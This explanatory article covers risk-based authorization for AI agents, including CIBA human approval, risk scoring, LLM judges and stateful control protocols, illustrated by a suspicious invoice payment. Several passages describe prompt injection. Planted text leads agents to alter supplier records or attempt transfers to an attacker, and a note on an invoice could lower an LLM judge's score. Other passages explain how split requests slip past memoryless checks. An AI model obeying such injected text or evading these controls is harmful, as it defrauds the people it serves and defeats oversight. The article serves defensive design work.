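# Risk-based authorization for AI agents, with human approval through client-initiated backchannel authentication (CIBA)

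## Why agents need a decision between allow and deny

Risk-based authorization is a form of access control in which a service estimates how much harm each request might do and uses that estimate to decide how to handle it. For AI agents, the service usually allows routine requests and holds unusual ones until a person approves or refuses them. It can ask that person through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a protocol that sends the approval request to the person's own phone or another device that the agent does not control. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind CIBA, proposed this combination for AI agents in October 2025.

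*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, that works in a loop with a large language model and a set of tools. In each round, the agent passes the model the information it has so far, invokes the tool that the model's output selects, and adds the result to the information for the next round. Each invocation is a tool call. Some tool calls only read a file, but others send a message, delete a server or pay a bill. Because the model's output selects each call while the task is running, no programmer has reviewed the choice beforehand. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and one of the task force's working groups has since adopted it.

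Suppose a company uses an agent to check invoices against orders and pay them. The agent asks to pay 10,000 euros to a supplier whose bank details changed the day before. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a criminal may have posed as the supplier from a hijacked mailbox and given the company their own account number. The invoice, the amount and the supplier's name look the same in both cases.

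Both halves of this example are realistic. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, October 2026) reported that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust had begun a live pilot in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' portals. Such impersonation by email, known as business email compromise, is older than agent payments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

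### From the agent to the payment service

The company does not want to give its agent a banking password, since whoever holds the password can do everything its owner can. OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for this problem, replaces the password with a limited credential. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the client is the software that requests access, and the resource server holds the resources it requests. An authorization server issues the client an access token, a string that represents a specific scope (what the client may do) and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a user logs in at the authorization server, which issues a photo-printing service a token for the user's photos, so the service never sees the password. In the payment example, the agent is the client, the payment service is the resource server, and the agent already holds a token whose scope covers payments.

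The request then takes this path:

1. The model's output names the payment tool and fills in the supplier, the account number and the amount.
2. The agent attaches its access token and sends the call. The model itself must have no access to the token, Kasselman and colleagues insist, because a malicious text could otherwise manipulate it into giving the token away.
3. A gateway in front of the payment service intercepts the call. This is the policy enforcement point, the component that lets a request through or stops it.
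4. The gateway queries the policy decision point, a separate service that applies the company's rules and answers whether the request may go ahead.
5. On a yes, the gateway forwards the call and the payment service sends the money. On a no, the call ends there.

South favours separating authorization decisions from their enforcement because this lets application developers work on their own product while a security team manages the rules in one place.

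*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard format for steps 3 and 4, in which a query has a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. For the payment, the subject would be the agent, the action a payment of 10,000 euros and the resource the supplier's account, while the context could include the time of day and other circumstances. According to the specification, many decision points keep no records of their own and expect the enforcement point to supply every relevant attribute. Such a decision point will lack the one fact that makes the payment suspicious unless the gateway is set up to look up when the supplier's details last changed and include that date in the query.

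Gazitt and colleagues allow only two values for the decision in a reply, true if the request may go forward and false if it must not. An optional field can carry reasons or instructions to authenticate the user more strongly, but the decision has no value for "ask someone first".

### Three questions about one payment

The payment raises three questions: who is requesting it (authentication), whether that party may request it (authorization), and whether the company wants it made (approval). People constantly confuse the three, partly because one check often settles more than one of them. When a customer logs in to a bank and types in a transfer, the login shows who the customer is and the typing shows what the customer wants. When an agent enters the transfer, the login can still establish identity, but the entry doesn't by itself show that the customer wants the transfer.

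Authentication succeeds in the example. The agent presents a genuine credential, and the caller is the company's accounts-payable agent. Nobody has broken into anything on this side, so better authentication would not help.

Authorization probably goes smoothly too. The company gave the agent the right to pay registered suppliers, and this supplier is on the register.

The remaining option is approval, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes from a grant. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, while an approval is an explicit confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The finance manager who set up the agent made a grant, but nobody has confirmed that 10,000 euros should go to this particular account, and the manager may not know that the account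 exists. The paper also separates information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to make one. An email with new bank details is information, and if the agent pays because of it, a stranger has in effect approved the payment.

Many agent programs ask for approval by showing a confirmation button in their own window. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click on that button as authorization. They require the agent to turn the click into a grant that the authorization server has issued and others can verify, and they name CIBA as one way to do so. Although its name refers to authentication, CIBA serves here mainly to collect an approval. The person authenticates so that the authorization server can identify who gave it.

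### Why the simple arrangements fail

The company's existing arrangement, a payment token granted in advance, is the least trouble, but it lets the suspicious payment through because the token's scope cannot express the facts that matter. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) explains that scopes are enough for coarse permissions, such as read access to a profile, but cannot express a request like "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". It adds a structured field, authorization details, in which the client states the amount, the payee and the payee's account number.

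That remedy makes a precise permission possible, but someone still has to decide whether to grant it, and nobody can do that before the invoices arrive. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a general problem with agents: the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent may discover a resource or change tools only after seeing intermediate results. A grant broad enough to let the agent work will therefore cover some actions the user would have refused.

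A ban has the opposite defect. If the company forbids its agent to make any payments, the agent can do little more than read invoices. A narrower ban, say on any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past month, would stop the fraud in the example. But it would also stop payment to every honest supplier that had changed banks in that time, and those payments would fail until an employee noticed and made them by hand. The rule picks out the right payments to worry about, but with only allow and deny available, all it can do is block them.

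Asking a person to approve every call can take much longer than the work itself. South gives the example of an advertising agent. A marketing analyst tells it to "Reallocate budget to maximize click-through rate", and within seconds the agent makes hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. If there were three hundred calls and each prompt took ten seconds to read and answer, the analyst would spend fifty minutes approving them.

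No analyst would do this carefully, and that is a bigger problem than the lost time. South uses the term consent fatigue for what happens when people face too many prompts and begin to approve them by reflex. The prompts then stop protecting anything, but the records still show that a person agreed to each action. The accounts-payable agent's question about the changed bank account would appear among dozens of questions about ordinary invoices, in the same format, and the analyst would probably approve it by reflex too. South's cases are hypothetical, as is the whitepaper's example of one user with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. They show that agents could produce more prompts than a person can review carefully, but experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond.

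Not everyone can remove the person entirely, either. South notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but argues that having a person approve every autonomous action cannot be the way to provide it.

### The proposal of October 2025 and its alternatives

In its whitepaper announcement of 7 October 2025, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*, the OpenID Foundation argued that existing frameworks work well only because agents remain relatively simple, stay inside one organisation's systems and need frequent human oversight. South lists three designs for when these conditions no longer hold.

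In risk-based dynamic authorization, a policy decision point assesses the risk of the requested action in real time. It permits routine, low-risk actions automatically. An anomalous request triggers a CIBA flow, which asks a person for explicit approval out of band, over a separate channel from the one the agent uses. If the decision point counts a recent change of bank details as an anomaly, the 10,000 euro payment waits until someone at the company has reviewed it, while that morning's ordinary invoices are paid without review.

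With policy-as-code, the first design on the list, an administrator or user writes the agent's limits as rules that software can enforce, such as a budget, a tier of data or a maximum rate of calls. It takes few resources to run and is easy to inspect, and South recommends it for the advertising agent, whose calls are too many and too fast to approve individually. Its weakness is that someone has to think of each rule in advance. A policy that lets the agent pay registered suppliers up to 15,000 euros would allow the payment in the example. A rule about changed bank details would catch it, but the administrator would then be starting to list by hand what makes a payment risky.

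With intent-based authorization, the user approves a goal in ordinary language (South's example is "Book my travel for the upcoming conference") and the system translates it into a bundle of narrow permissions. This cuts the number of questions to one per task, but the user has to answer at the start, before anyone knows the details. A manager who approves "pay this month's invoices" has also approved the suspicious payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) describes a risk in the translation itself: people and software can read a term like "sensitive data" differently depending on the context, so the user should review the resulting formal rules before they take effect.

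The designs combine easily. In another of South's scenarios, an agent spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee and uses CIBA to ask the right decision-maker for approval when a signing bonus exceeds the policy limit. A fixed rule triggers the request, so no one has to compute a risk.

With risk-based authorization, the service judges each request when it arrives, so it can take yesterday's change of bank details into account. The design therefore depends heavily on the quality of that judgement, but the three sentences include no method for estimating risk and no threshold at which a request stops being routine. They also treat "low-risk" and "anomalous" as opposites, although a first payment to a new stationery supplier is anomalous and nearly harmless, and a fraudster who has studied the company's habits will try to send an invoice that looks routine. Finally, they don't cover requests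 so dangerous that the service should refuse them without asking anyone for approval.

CIBA is not a perfect fit because the client starts the exchange, whereas in the example the need for approval becomes apparent at the gateway, after the agent has begun to act. Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required* that CIBA "gets close" and points to a newer draft in which the protected service issues the demand for approval.

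In a paper published nine months before the whitepaper, with the same lead author, South and colleagues addressed the harder problem of when to ask for approval. They recommended asking during a task when an operation is borderline or high-risk, so that users need not foresee every case in a fixed policy. They also warned of "prompt fatigue", which the whitepaper calls consent fatigue. Prompting users less often requires the system to sort requests correctly, and they noted that it may still prompt too often or may let critical operations through unnoticed. Reducing one error tends to increase the other unless the sorting improves.

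They advised writing firm policies for common situations and keeping prompts for rare or particularly sensitive ones. A policy can combine the two by sending a person any request for a resource that it neither explicitly approves nor explicitly forbids. This is a reasonable default, but if the policy approved suppliers by name, it would still miss the payment in the example, because the account changed while the supplier's name stayed the same.

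## How a single request is given a risk score

To hold back the 10,000 euro payment while the morning's other invoices go through, the decision point needs a way to rank requests by how much harm they may do. A risk score is a number that does this. In its classic form it is the average loss to expect from a request:

risk = probability of harm × size of loss

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 euros is a risk of 10 euros, and so is a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 euros.

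Risk is a property of the individual request. It is often confused with sensitivity and trust, which both affect it. Sensitivity is a property of the resource, so the company's bank account is sensitive whoever draws on it. Trust is a property of the requester, and an agent may earn it through months of correct payments. In the example, the company has good reason to trust its agent, and the payment draws on the same bank account as every ordinary invoice, but the request is still much riskier than the others because of where the money is going. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues point out in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* that traditional security labels are fixed assessments of sensitivity, although the damage a document might do in the wrong hands is uncertain.

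### From secret documents to bands of risk

The idea of scoring each request comes from the handling of military secrets. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the American classification system and found that people were working around it. Clearances took so long that many soldiers could not in practice get one, and staff quietly gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings (The Washington Times, 2004). Decisions were based only on the damage a document could do if it leaked, and the panel wanted them to depend on the risk of each transaction. For instance, showing someone a secret document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing them a paper copy.

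JASON also rejected minimizing risk as a goal, calling it "the wrong metric" in a passage quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). Every operation carries some risk, so a country that accepts none has to stop operating. The panel proposed first deciding how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing in a year, then widening access until the risk reached that level. The same reasoning applies to an accounts-payable agent, which can rule out fraudulent payments only by making no payments.

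The panel suggested a unit of risk, the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day, but no formula for calculating it. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), from IBM and the Department of Defense, supplied one in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*. They defined quantified risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. They argued that the traditional rule, which lets a reader open a document only if the reader's clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity, amounts to estimating the probability of a leak as zero when the clearance is high enough and one when it is not, and they replaced that jump with a curve.

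In their worked example, sensitivity *s* and clearance *t* each run from 1 to 10, and the calculation has four steps:

1. A temptation index, 10^(*s* − *t*) / (11 − *s*), rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance.
2. An S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − index)), turns the index into the probability *P*₁ that the reader leaks the document on purpose.
3. The formula *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂ adds the probability *P*₂ of a slip of the tongue, without counting twice the cases where both happen.
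4. The result, multiplied by the document's value of 10^*s*, is the risk.

In this example, which leaves out slips of the tongue, a document of sensitivity 5 is worth 100,000 units. For a reader with clearance 5, the probability of a leak is 5.6% and the risk is about 5,600 units. For a reader with clearance 4, the probability is 20.9% and the risk is about 20,900. At clearance 3, a leak is almost certain and the risk is close to the full 100,000. The difference in trust between clearance 5 and clearance 3 multiplies the risk by about 18.

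The order of these results is more believable than their size. The same curve gives even the most trusted reader of the least sensitive document a 4.7% chance of leaking it, a figure that follows from parameters Cheng and colleagues chose without counting any leaks. They called the assignment of probabilities a guess and required only that the probability rise with the index. They defended this by arguing that every access policy is a guess too.

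Their model then divides the risk scale into three bands. It allows requests below a "soft boundary" and denies those above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows requests with mitigation, such as closer auditing, running the program in isolation, or deducting the excess risk from the user's personal budget for exceptions. In an agent system, the soft boundary corresponds to the permit threshold and the hard boundary to the deny threshold.

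Payment requests in the middle band need different treatment. Closer auditing may deter an employee who fears dismissal, but it has no effect on a stranger who already has the money. The October 2025 proposal therefore holds the request until a person answers, whereas most measures in the 2007 model allow access under supervision.

### What the score draws on

The 2007 calculation needed only a reader's clearance and a document's label. Scoring an agent's request takes more inputs, because an agent can use the same token to make very different requests from one minute to the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of risk to weigh before a tool call: action, resource, context, delegation and the agent's behaviour.

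Each input is only as reliable as the system that supplies it, and the agent can influence some of these systems. This is a risk even if the agent is not malicious. In a prompt injection, an attacker controls the model's output by planting instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or an invoice. The table shows the five inputs for the payment.

| Input | In the payment | Where the datum comes from | Could the agent falsify it? |
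|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A transfer of 10,000 euros | The tool call that the gateway intercepts | No, if the gateway scores the same call that it forwards |
| Resource | The supplier's account, changed yesterday | The supplier register | Only if the agent can edit the register |
| Context | An outsider's email that may lie behind the new account number | A record of the texts that reached the model | Yes, if the agent keeps the record |
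| Delegation | The finance manager's grant, with its limits and expiry date | The signed access token | No, but the token may leave out earlier steps in the delegation |
| Behaviour | The amount and payee compared with earlier payments | The gateway's own log | Not the log itself, though the agent's past actions fill it |

The date of the bank change is the most useful information in the example, but the company can lose it through careless permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, describes an invoice agent with broad write access. A prompt injection causes the agent to alter supplier records and then start fraudulent payments. An agent with that access might also be able to overwrite the date of the last change. The scorer can rely on the register only if the agent that pays suppliers has no permission to edit supplier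 records.

Scoring the action requires accurate information about what the tool does, even though the gateway reads the call directly. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's published description may be malicious or out of date. If a tool's description says it prepares a draft payment but it actually sends the money, the scorer will rate it as nearly harmless. They recommend checking the description against what the tool can do, and checking again whenever it changes.

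Context is the hardest input to obtain. A gateway in front of the payment service receives the amount, the account and the token, but it may have no information about the agent's current task or whether an outsider's text influenced the call. A checkpoint next to the model has more of this information, but calls can bypass it by taking another route. If the gateway gets the missing context from the agent, the decision depends on what Surapani and colleagues call "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

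Cryptographic attestation cannot show whether an agent's stated intent is true either. It proves only that the agent runs a particular version of its code and model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestation for high-risk agents, and its token format can also carry claims about the agent's intent, such as "process_invoice", and about the level of risk. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains that a verified environment cannot guarantee what the agent will do in it, because the agent's reasoning is not fixed in advance. An accounts-payable agent misled by a fraudster's email would still pass attestation, because it would still be running the code that the company approved.

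### The payment in numbers

Once the decision point has reliable inputs, it can combine them using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given evidence. All figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that there is one fraudulent payment for every 10,000 honest ones. These are the prior odds, before anyone looks at the details. Suppose also that a recent change of bank details is 50 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones, say because it precedes half of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

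odds of fraud = 1/10,000 × 50 = 1/200

probability of fraud = 1/201, or about 0.5%

expected loss = 0.5% × 10,000 euros, or about 50 euros

Counting payments gives the same answer. Suppose there are a million honest payments and a hundred fraudulent ones. Of these, 10,000 honest payments and 50 fraudulent ones follow a recent change, which is 200 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

The expected loss was about 1 euro before the decision point checked the bank details, and one date from the supplier register raised it to about 50 euros. Even so, 200 out of 201 such payments are honest, so a rule that refused them all would nearly always be wrong. Whether a 50 euro expected loss justifies interrupting someone depends on the company's thresholds.

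The loss is uncertain too. If the bank could usually recover half the money, the expected loss would fall to 25 euros. It would rise if nobody noticed the fraud and the next invoices were paid to the same account. An average also doesn't show how much the outcomes vary, so a guaranteed loss of 50 euros gets the same score as a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000. Cheng and colleagues suggested that a system could consider the variance of the loss as well as its average, which would let a company treat rare large losses more strictly.

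Multiplying the odds again for a second signal overstates the risk if both signals reflect the same fact. Suppose that a first payment to an account number is 40 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. The 10,000 euro payment has this feature, but so does almost every payment made the day after a supplier changes its bank details, whether the supplier is honest or not. The second signal therefore adds nothing to the first. If the scorer still multiplies by 40, it gets odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17% and an expected loss of about 1,700 euros, which overstates the risk more than thirtyfold.

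Bayes' rule still works if the second factor is the likelihood ratio of a first payment *among payments that follow a bank change*, which is about 1. Estimating such conditional ratios for every combination of signals takes far more data than most companies have. As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues suggest putting closely related factors into small groups, calculating the joint probability within each group, and treating the groups as independent of one another. For the payment, one group could cover the account (its age, its country and the date of the change) and another the invoice. This is still an approximation, but it removes the worst double counting.

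Reassuring signals can cause the opposite error. Suppose the invoice matches an order, the amount is normal and the supplier's name is correct, and the scorer halves the odds of fraud for each. The expected loss drops from 50 euros to about 6. But a criminal who has read the supplier's mailbox will get all three right, so together they are hardly better evidence of honesty than one alone. Halving the odds three times therefore understates the risk of carefully prepared fraud.

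### Fixed rules and trained models

The simplest scorer is a set of hand-written rules. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample policy for an invoice agent. The policy lets the agent pay if it acts for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70. The payment in the example fails because it exceeds the limit. If the fraudster had asked for 4,900, the decision would have depended entirely on the risk score, which the guide gives no formula for calculating.

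Kurtz and Krawiecka propose rating each request on four scales: how sensitive the data are, how hard the action is to undo, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the agent's task. A weighted formula combines the ratings into a risk score, and each organisation chooses its own weights. They describe the scales, weights and thresholds as a provisional starting point for experiments.

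If the formula adds the weighted ratings, as many scoring schemes do, the result is no longer an expected loss. An odd but harmless request, such as a first order of printer paper at two in the morning, gets points for being odd even though there is almost nothing to lose. Multiplying a probability by a loss keeps the risk tiny when the loss is tiny, however strange the request is. A sum is easier to set up because nobody has to estimate a probability, but the company can't tell from a total of 60 points how much money is at stake.

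Rules and fixed formulas return the same score for the same data, take almost no time to run, and let an auditor repeat the calculation. They also don't interpret text, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can affect them only by corrupting one of their inputs. Their weakness is coverage, since a rule about bank changes won't help when an agent starts doing something the rule's author never considered.

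A trained model learns its weights from past requests that people have labelled as harmful or legitimate. It can learn that a bank change and a first payment usually occur together, and so avoid counting the same risk twice, as a naive formula would. It also gives the same score for the same inputs until someone replaces the model, and it is usually fast. However, getting enough examples is difficult. At the illustrative rate of one fraud in 10,000, a company that has made 100,000 payments has about ten frauds to learn from, and it may have labelled some of them as legitimate because it never discovered the fraud. A bank or payment network has many more to learn from. For newer agent tasks, such as reconfiguring a server, there may be no labelled examples of harm, but the model will still return a score for a request unlike anything in its training data.

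### A language model as judge

The novel request is the case for a language model. It can read an unfamiliar goal and reason about which tools the goal requires, even if nobody has written a rule for it or collected examples. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, developed this idea at Cisco. Their judge assesses a whole task before the agent starts it:

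1. The organisation gives every tool a fixed risk score, which it takes from its inventory of systems, from data classification labels or from an analysis of the harm to the business.
2. The agent submits its goal in ordinary language to an authorization service.
3. The service passes the goal to the judge, along with the list of tools and their scores and some general principles, such as a preference for read-only access.
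4. The judge writes a policy that names the tools and operations the task needs.
5. It combines the risk scores of those tools into one composite score. The authors suggest the maximum as a simple and cautious choice.
6. It estimates its own uncertainty about the policy on a scale from 0 to 1.
7. A separate decision engine compares both numbers with thresholds. If either is too high, a security officer reviews the request. Otherwise the service issues a token for the task.

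The composite score measures how critical the tools are, while the uncertainty estimate measures how far to rely on the judge's plan for using them. Keeping the two separate means that an unusual request with low-risk tools still reaches a person. In a single combined score, the low risk could hide high uncertainty about the plan.

Fleming and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 and restoring the backup 7.0, so the composite score is 9.5. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The thresholds are 8.0 for the composite score and 0.6 for uncertainty, so both numbers trigger a human review. In the second case, an agent counts the day's new sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel. The risk scores are 3.0 and 2.0, so the composite is 3.0. The uncertainty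 is 0.10, and the agent gets its token immediately.

Both cases and their numbers are hypothetical. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, so it contains no evidence on how often such a judge would miss a dangerous task or stop a harmless one.

The design would also struggle with the suspicious payment, because the fixed scores belong to tools and the agent uses the same payment tool for every invoice. If that tool scores 8.5, every task that involves a payment goes to the security officer. If it scores 7.5, the suspicious payment passes with the rest, because "pay this month's invoices" is a routine goal and gives the judge no reason to be uncertain. The score does not reflect yesterday's change of bank details, so it measures the sensitivity of the tool more than the risk of the request. The paper lists a risk score that changes with events as future work.

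The uncertainty estimate also has problems. The paper lists three ways to obtain it: run the model several times with parts of its network randomly switched off and measure how much the answers vary, ask several different models and measure how much they disagree, or sample several answers from one model and compare their meaning. In the step-by-step procedure, however, the judge simply reflects on the request and reports a number. Even the more careful methods measure consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake will look certain. The decision engine needs calibrated estimates, meaning that when the judge reports 10% uncertainty, about one policy in ten should turn out to be wrong. Fleming and colleagues leave this for future research, and in September 2026 Surapani and colleagues still regarded calibration as the main open question about pre-invocation scoring.

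Using a language model also makes scores less reproducible. A model that samples its answers may send one request to a person and approve an identical one the next day, and an auditor who repeats the query may get a third result. Using ordinary code for steps that don't need a language model, such as finding the maximum of a list of scores, avoids some of this variation.

The judge is also slower than a rule, and running it several times to measure its uncertainty multiplies the delay. The delay matters a great deal for an agent that makes hundreds of calls within seconds, but hardly at all for a request that will wait several minutes for a person anyway. Fleming and colleagues suggest storing the results for tasks the system has already approved and reusing them for identical requests. This would be a mistake for payments, since the task description can be identical from one month to the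 next even though the supplier's account has changed.

The most serious weakness is that an attacker can write text that the judge reads. A note on the fraudulent invoice might state that the finance department has already confirmed the new account by telephone. The note doesn't affect a rule that reads the date from the supplier register, but it may cause a language model to lower the risk score. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a crafted task description could manipulate the judge, and suggest using separate models for planning and risk assessment as a possible defence.

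Kurtz and Krawiecka propose that a small model check any high-scoring request against the agent's original task, and they require this model to run outside the agent's trust boundary and apart from its reasoning. The protection is incomplete, because the check still takes the agent's current execution context as an input, and that may include the attacker's email. The suspicious payment would also fit the task well, because the agent's task is to pay a supplier's invoice. When a high-scoring request fits the task well, they suggest that extra logging and a later review may be enough, but the payment would already have gone through before the review.

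A language model is safer as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement for them. Surapani and colleagues insist that a score must never override an absolute prohibition, and should be used only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs further approval or more logging. A company can apply the same principle by letting the language model's answer raise, but never lower, a score produced by rules or a trained model. At worst, the note on the invoice could then keep the language model from adding to the 50 euros of expected loss already assigned for the change of bank details.

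## Anomaly and history: what one request cannot show

The change of bank details raised the expected loss on the 10,000 euro payment from 1 euro to 50 euros. The October 2025 proposal uses a different test. It sends a request to a person when the request is anomalous, meaning that it departs from the agent's usual or expected behaviour. This test requires a baseline, a description of what is usual for that agent or that kind of task.

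*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a security framework from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, builds a baseline from logs. It sorts past tasks into categories with similar goals. For each category, it records how many tool calls the agent made, how many of them changed data or contacted a third party, and how much text the model processed. It sets a limit for each measure at the 95th percentile of attack-free runs, so about one attack-free run in twenty exceeds it. With three limits, between 5% and 15% of attack-free runs exceed at least one. If attacks are rare, most runs that exceed a limit are attack-free.

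The outcome also depends on what the baseline describes. The 10,000 euro payment is normal in its amount, supplier and time of day, and it takes no more tool calls than any other. It is an anomaly only if the baseline includes the account numbers the agent has paid before.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Suppose the agent pays the electricity bill two weeks early because the office is closing for the holidays. This is unusual but harmless. An anomaly trigger would send someone a needless approval request. A risk score would hardly change, because the money is going to the right company.

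Suppose nobody noticed the fraud in the example, and the company has paid the criminal's account every month for half a year. The next payment is harmful but not unusual, because the baseline now includes the earlier ones, so the trigger misses it. A risk score could still catch it with evidence from outside the agent's history, such as a bank's warning about the account.

A harmful series can also consist of small, ordinary steps. Instead of one invoice for 10,000 euros, the criminal might send twenty for 500. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lists a database's records through many small queries. A trigger that compares each request with a typical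 single request misses all of these. It can catch them only if its baseline also covers counts or totals over time.

A new agent has no baseline, so the anomaly trigger has to rely on a default. Treating every request as anomalous would send the finance manager a great many prompts in the first week, while treating none as anomalous would disable the trigger when the company knows least about the agent. RATION leans permissive by letting a task that fits no category use every available tool, up to the highest limits found in any category.

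A similar problem arises when an agent's job changes. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at Barclays, compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for its current goal, so that a legitimate change of task does not look like a fault. The company still needs some record of how agents normally pursue the new goal.

### Why thresholds cannot replace memory

A decision point without memory computes its answer from the request alone, so it gives identical requests identical answers. If it approves one payment of 500 euros, it also approves the next nineteen identical ones. A threshold low enough to stop the twentieth payment also stops the first. A more sophisticated score doesn't help, because the request contains no record of the nineteen earlier payments. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, sums this up as "The requirement is state, not configuration",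 where state means a stored record of what has happened.

The record can be kept outside the decision point. Fernandez sent ten identical transfer requests to Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that evaluates each request separately, and it approved all ten. When the calling software added a running count to each query, the engine refused requests once the count reached the limit. A gateway could supply such a count in the context field of an ordinary authorization query, but it would then have to keep the count correct when several requests arrive at once.

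### The Agent Control Protocol

Fernandez's own protocol makes the history part of the decision. It is a specification with working reference software, and it gives each request a score from 0 to 100:

score = min(100, capability + resource + context + history + anomaly)

| Term | What it measures | Example points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The kind of action | Reading data 0, making a payment 35 |
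| Resource | The sensitivity of what the agent acts on | Public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 |
| Context | The circumstances of the request | Address outside the company network 20, outside working hours 15 |
| History | The agent's record over the past 24 hours | Recent denial 20, unusual frequency 15 |
| Anomaly | Counts of the agent's requests and denials | More than 10 requests of the same kind in a minute 20, at least 3 in five minutes 15, at least 3 denials in 24 hours 15 |

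With the default settings for a standard agent, the protocol approves requests that score 39 or below, escalates those that score from 40 to 69, and denies those that score 70 or above. Three denials within ten minutes start a cooldown, during which the protocol blocks all the agent's requests, whatever their score. The cooldown lasts five minutes by default.

Because the formula is fixed, an auditor can recalculate a decision, but also needs the stored history to do so. The score is a sum of points, not an expected loss, and a single denial can add points under both history and anomaly.

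Another limitation is that the published formula gives the suspicious payment in the example the same score as any other invoice, because it has no term for the amount or for a change of bank details. If the company labels its bank account as sensitive, every invoice scores 35 + 15 = 50 and goes to a person, and if it labels the account as public, every invoice scores 35 and passes. A company could add a term to the context, for example 20 points for bank details that changed in the past month. With the public label, the suspicious payment would then score 55 and go to a person, while ordinary invoices would stay at 35.

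A demonstration with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, had the same problem. Fernandez planted an instruction in the results of a weather tool, and the model twice tried to transfer 9,999 dollars to an attacker. The protocol scored both transfers 80 and denied them. It then gave a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars to a savings account the same score and denied that too. Fernandez had labelled both destinations as restricted to keep the test simple, and notes that a real savings account would probably be labelled sensitive, which would send the transfer to a person for approval.

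### Five hundred ordinary requests

To isolate the effect of memory, Fernandez sent 500 identical transfer requests from one agent through two versions of the engine. Each request had a base score of 35, low enough for approval. Both versions used the same formula and thresholds, but in one, every query about the agent's history returned zero.

The memoryless version approved all 500 requests, but the version with memory let only the first 2 run unattended. At the third request, the points for repetition raised the score to 50, and the engine escalated requests 3 through 10. At the eleventh, the points for speed raised the score to 70, and the engine denied requests 11 through 13. The third denial started the cooldown, which blocked the remaining 487.

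This is strong evidence for the logical point, since the two versions differed only in memory. It is much weaker evidence about performance in a real company, because the workload was synthetic. All 500 requests carried the same timestamp, so none aged out of the counts. The engine also recorded each request before scoring it. The protocol normally scores first, which would delay each step by one request. Most importantly, the test had no honest traffic to distinguish from the abuse. If an accounts-payable agent sent 500 genuine payments from one company account in the same burst, and the protocol treated that account as the resource, it would stop the payments in exactly the same way.

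Approved requests do not erase earlier denials. In another test, an agent alternated between forbidden transfers and harmless reads, and the cooldown still began after the third denial, at the fifth request. The cooldown then blocked the harmless reads too.

### False denials from pooled activity

An engine that remembers earlier requests can wrongly raise a new request's risk score because of unrelated activity. Version 2.0 of the protocol's scoring rules counted all of an agent's requests together when it checked how quickly the agent was making them. Fernandez had an agent read public data 11 times, which scored 0 each time, and then request one transfer from a sensitive account. With a clean history, the transfer scored 50, which would have sent it to a person for approval. After the 11 reads, it scored 70, and the engine denied it without asking anyone.

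Version 3.0 counts requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. In the same test, the transfer scored 50 again, while 11 repeated transfers from one account still raised the score to 85 and led to a denial. However, activity spread over many resources no longer adds up to one high count. For the accounts-payable agent, the result depends on what the company defines as the resource. If it is the company's own bank account, a normal payment run can trigger a denial. Defining it as each supplier's account lets the payment run pass, but twenty small payments to twenty accounts then look unrelated.

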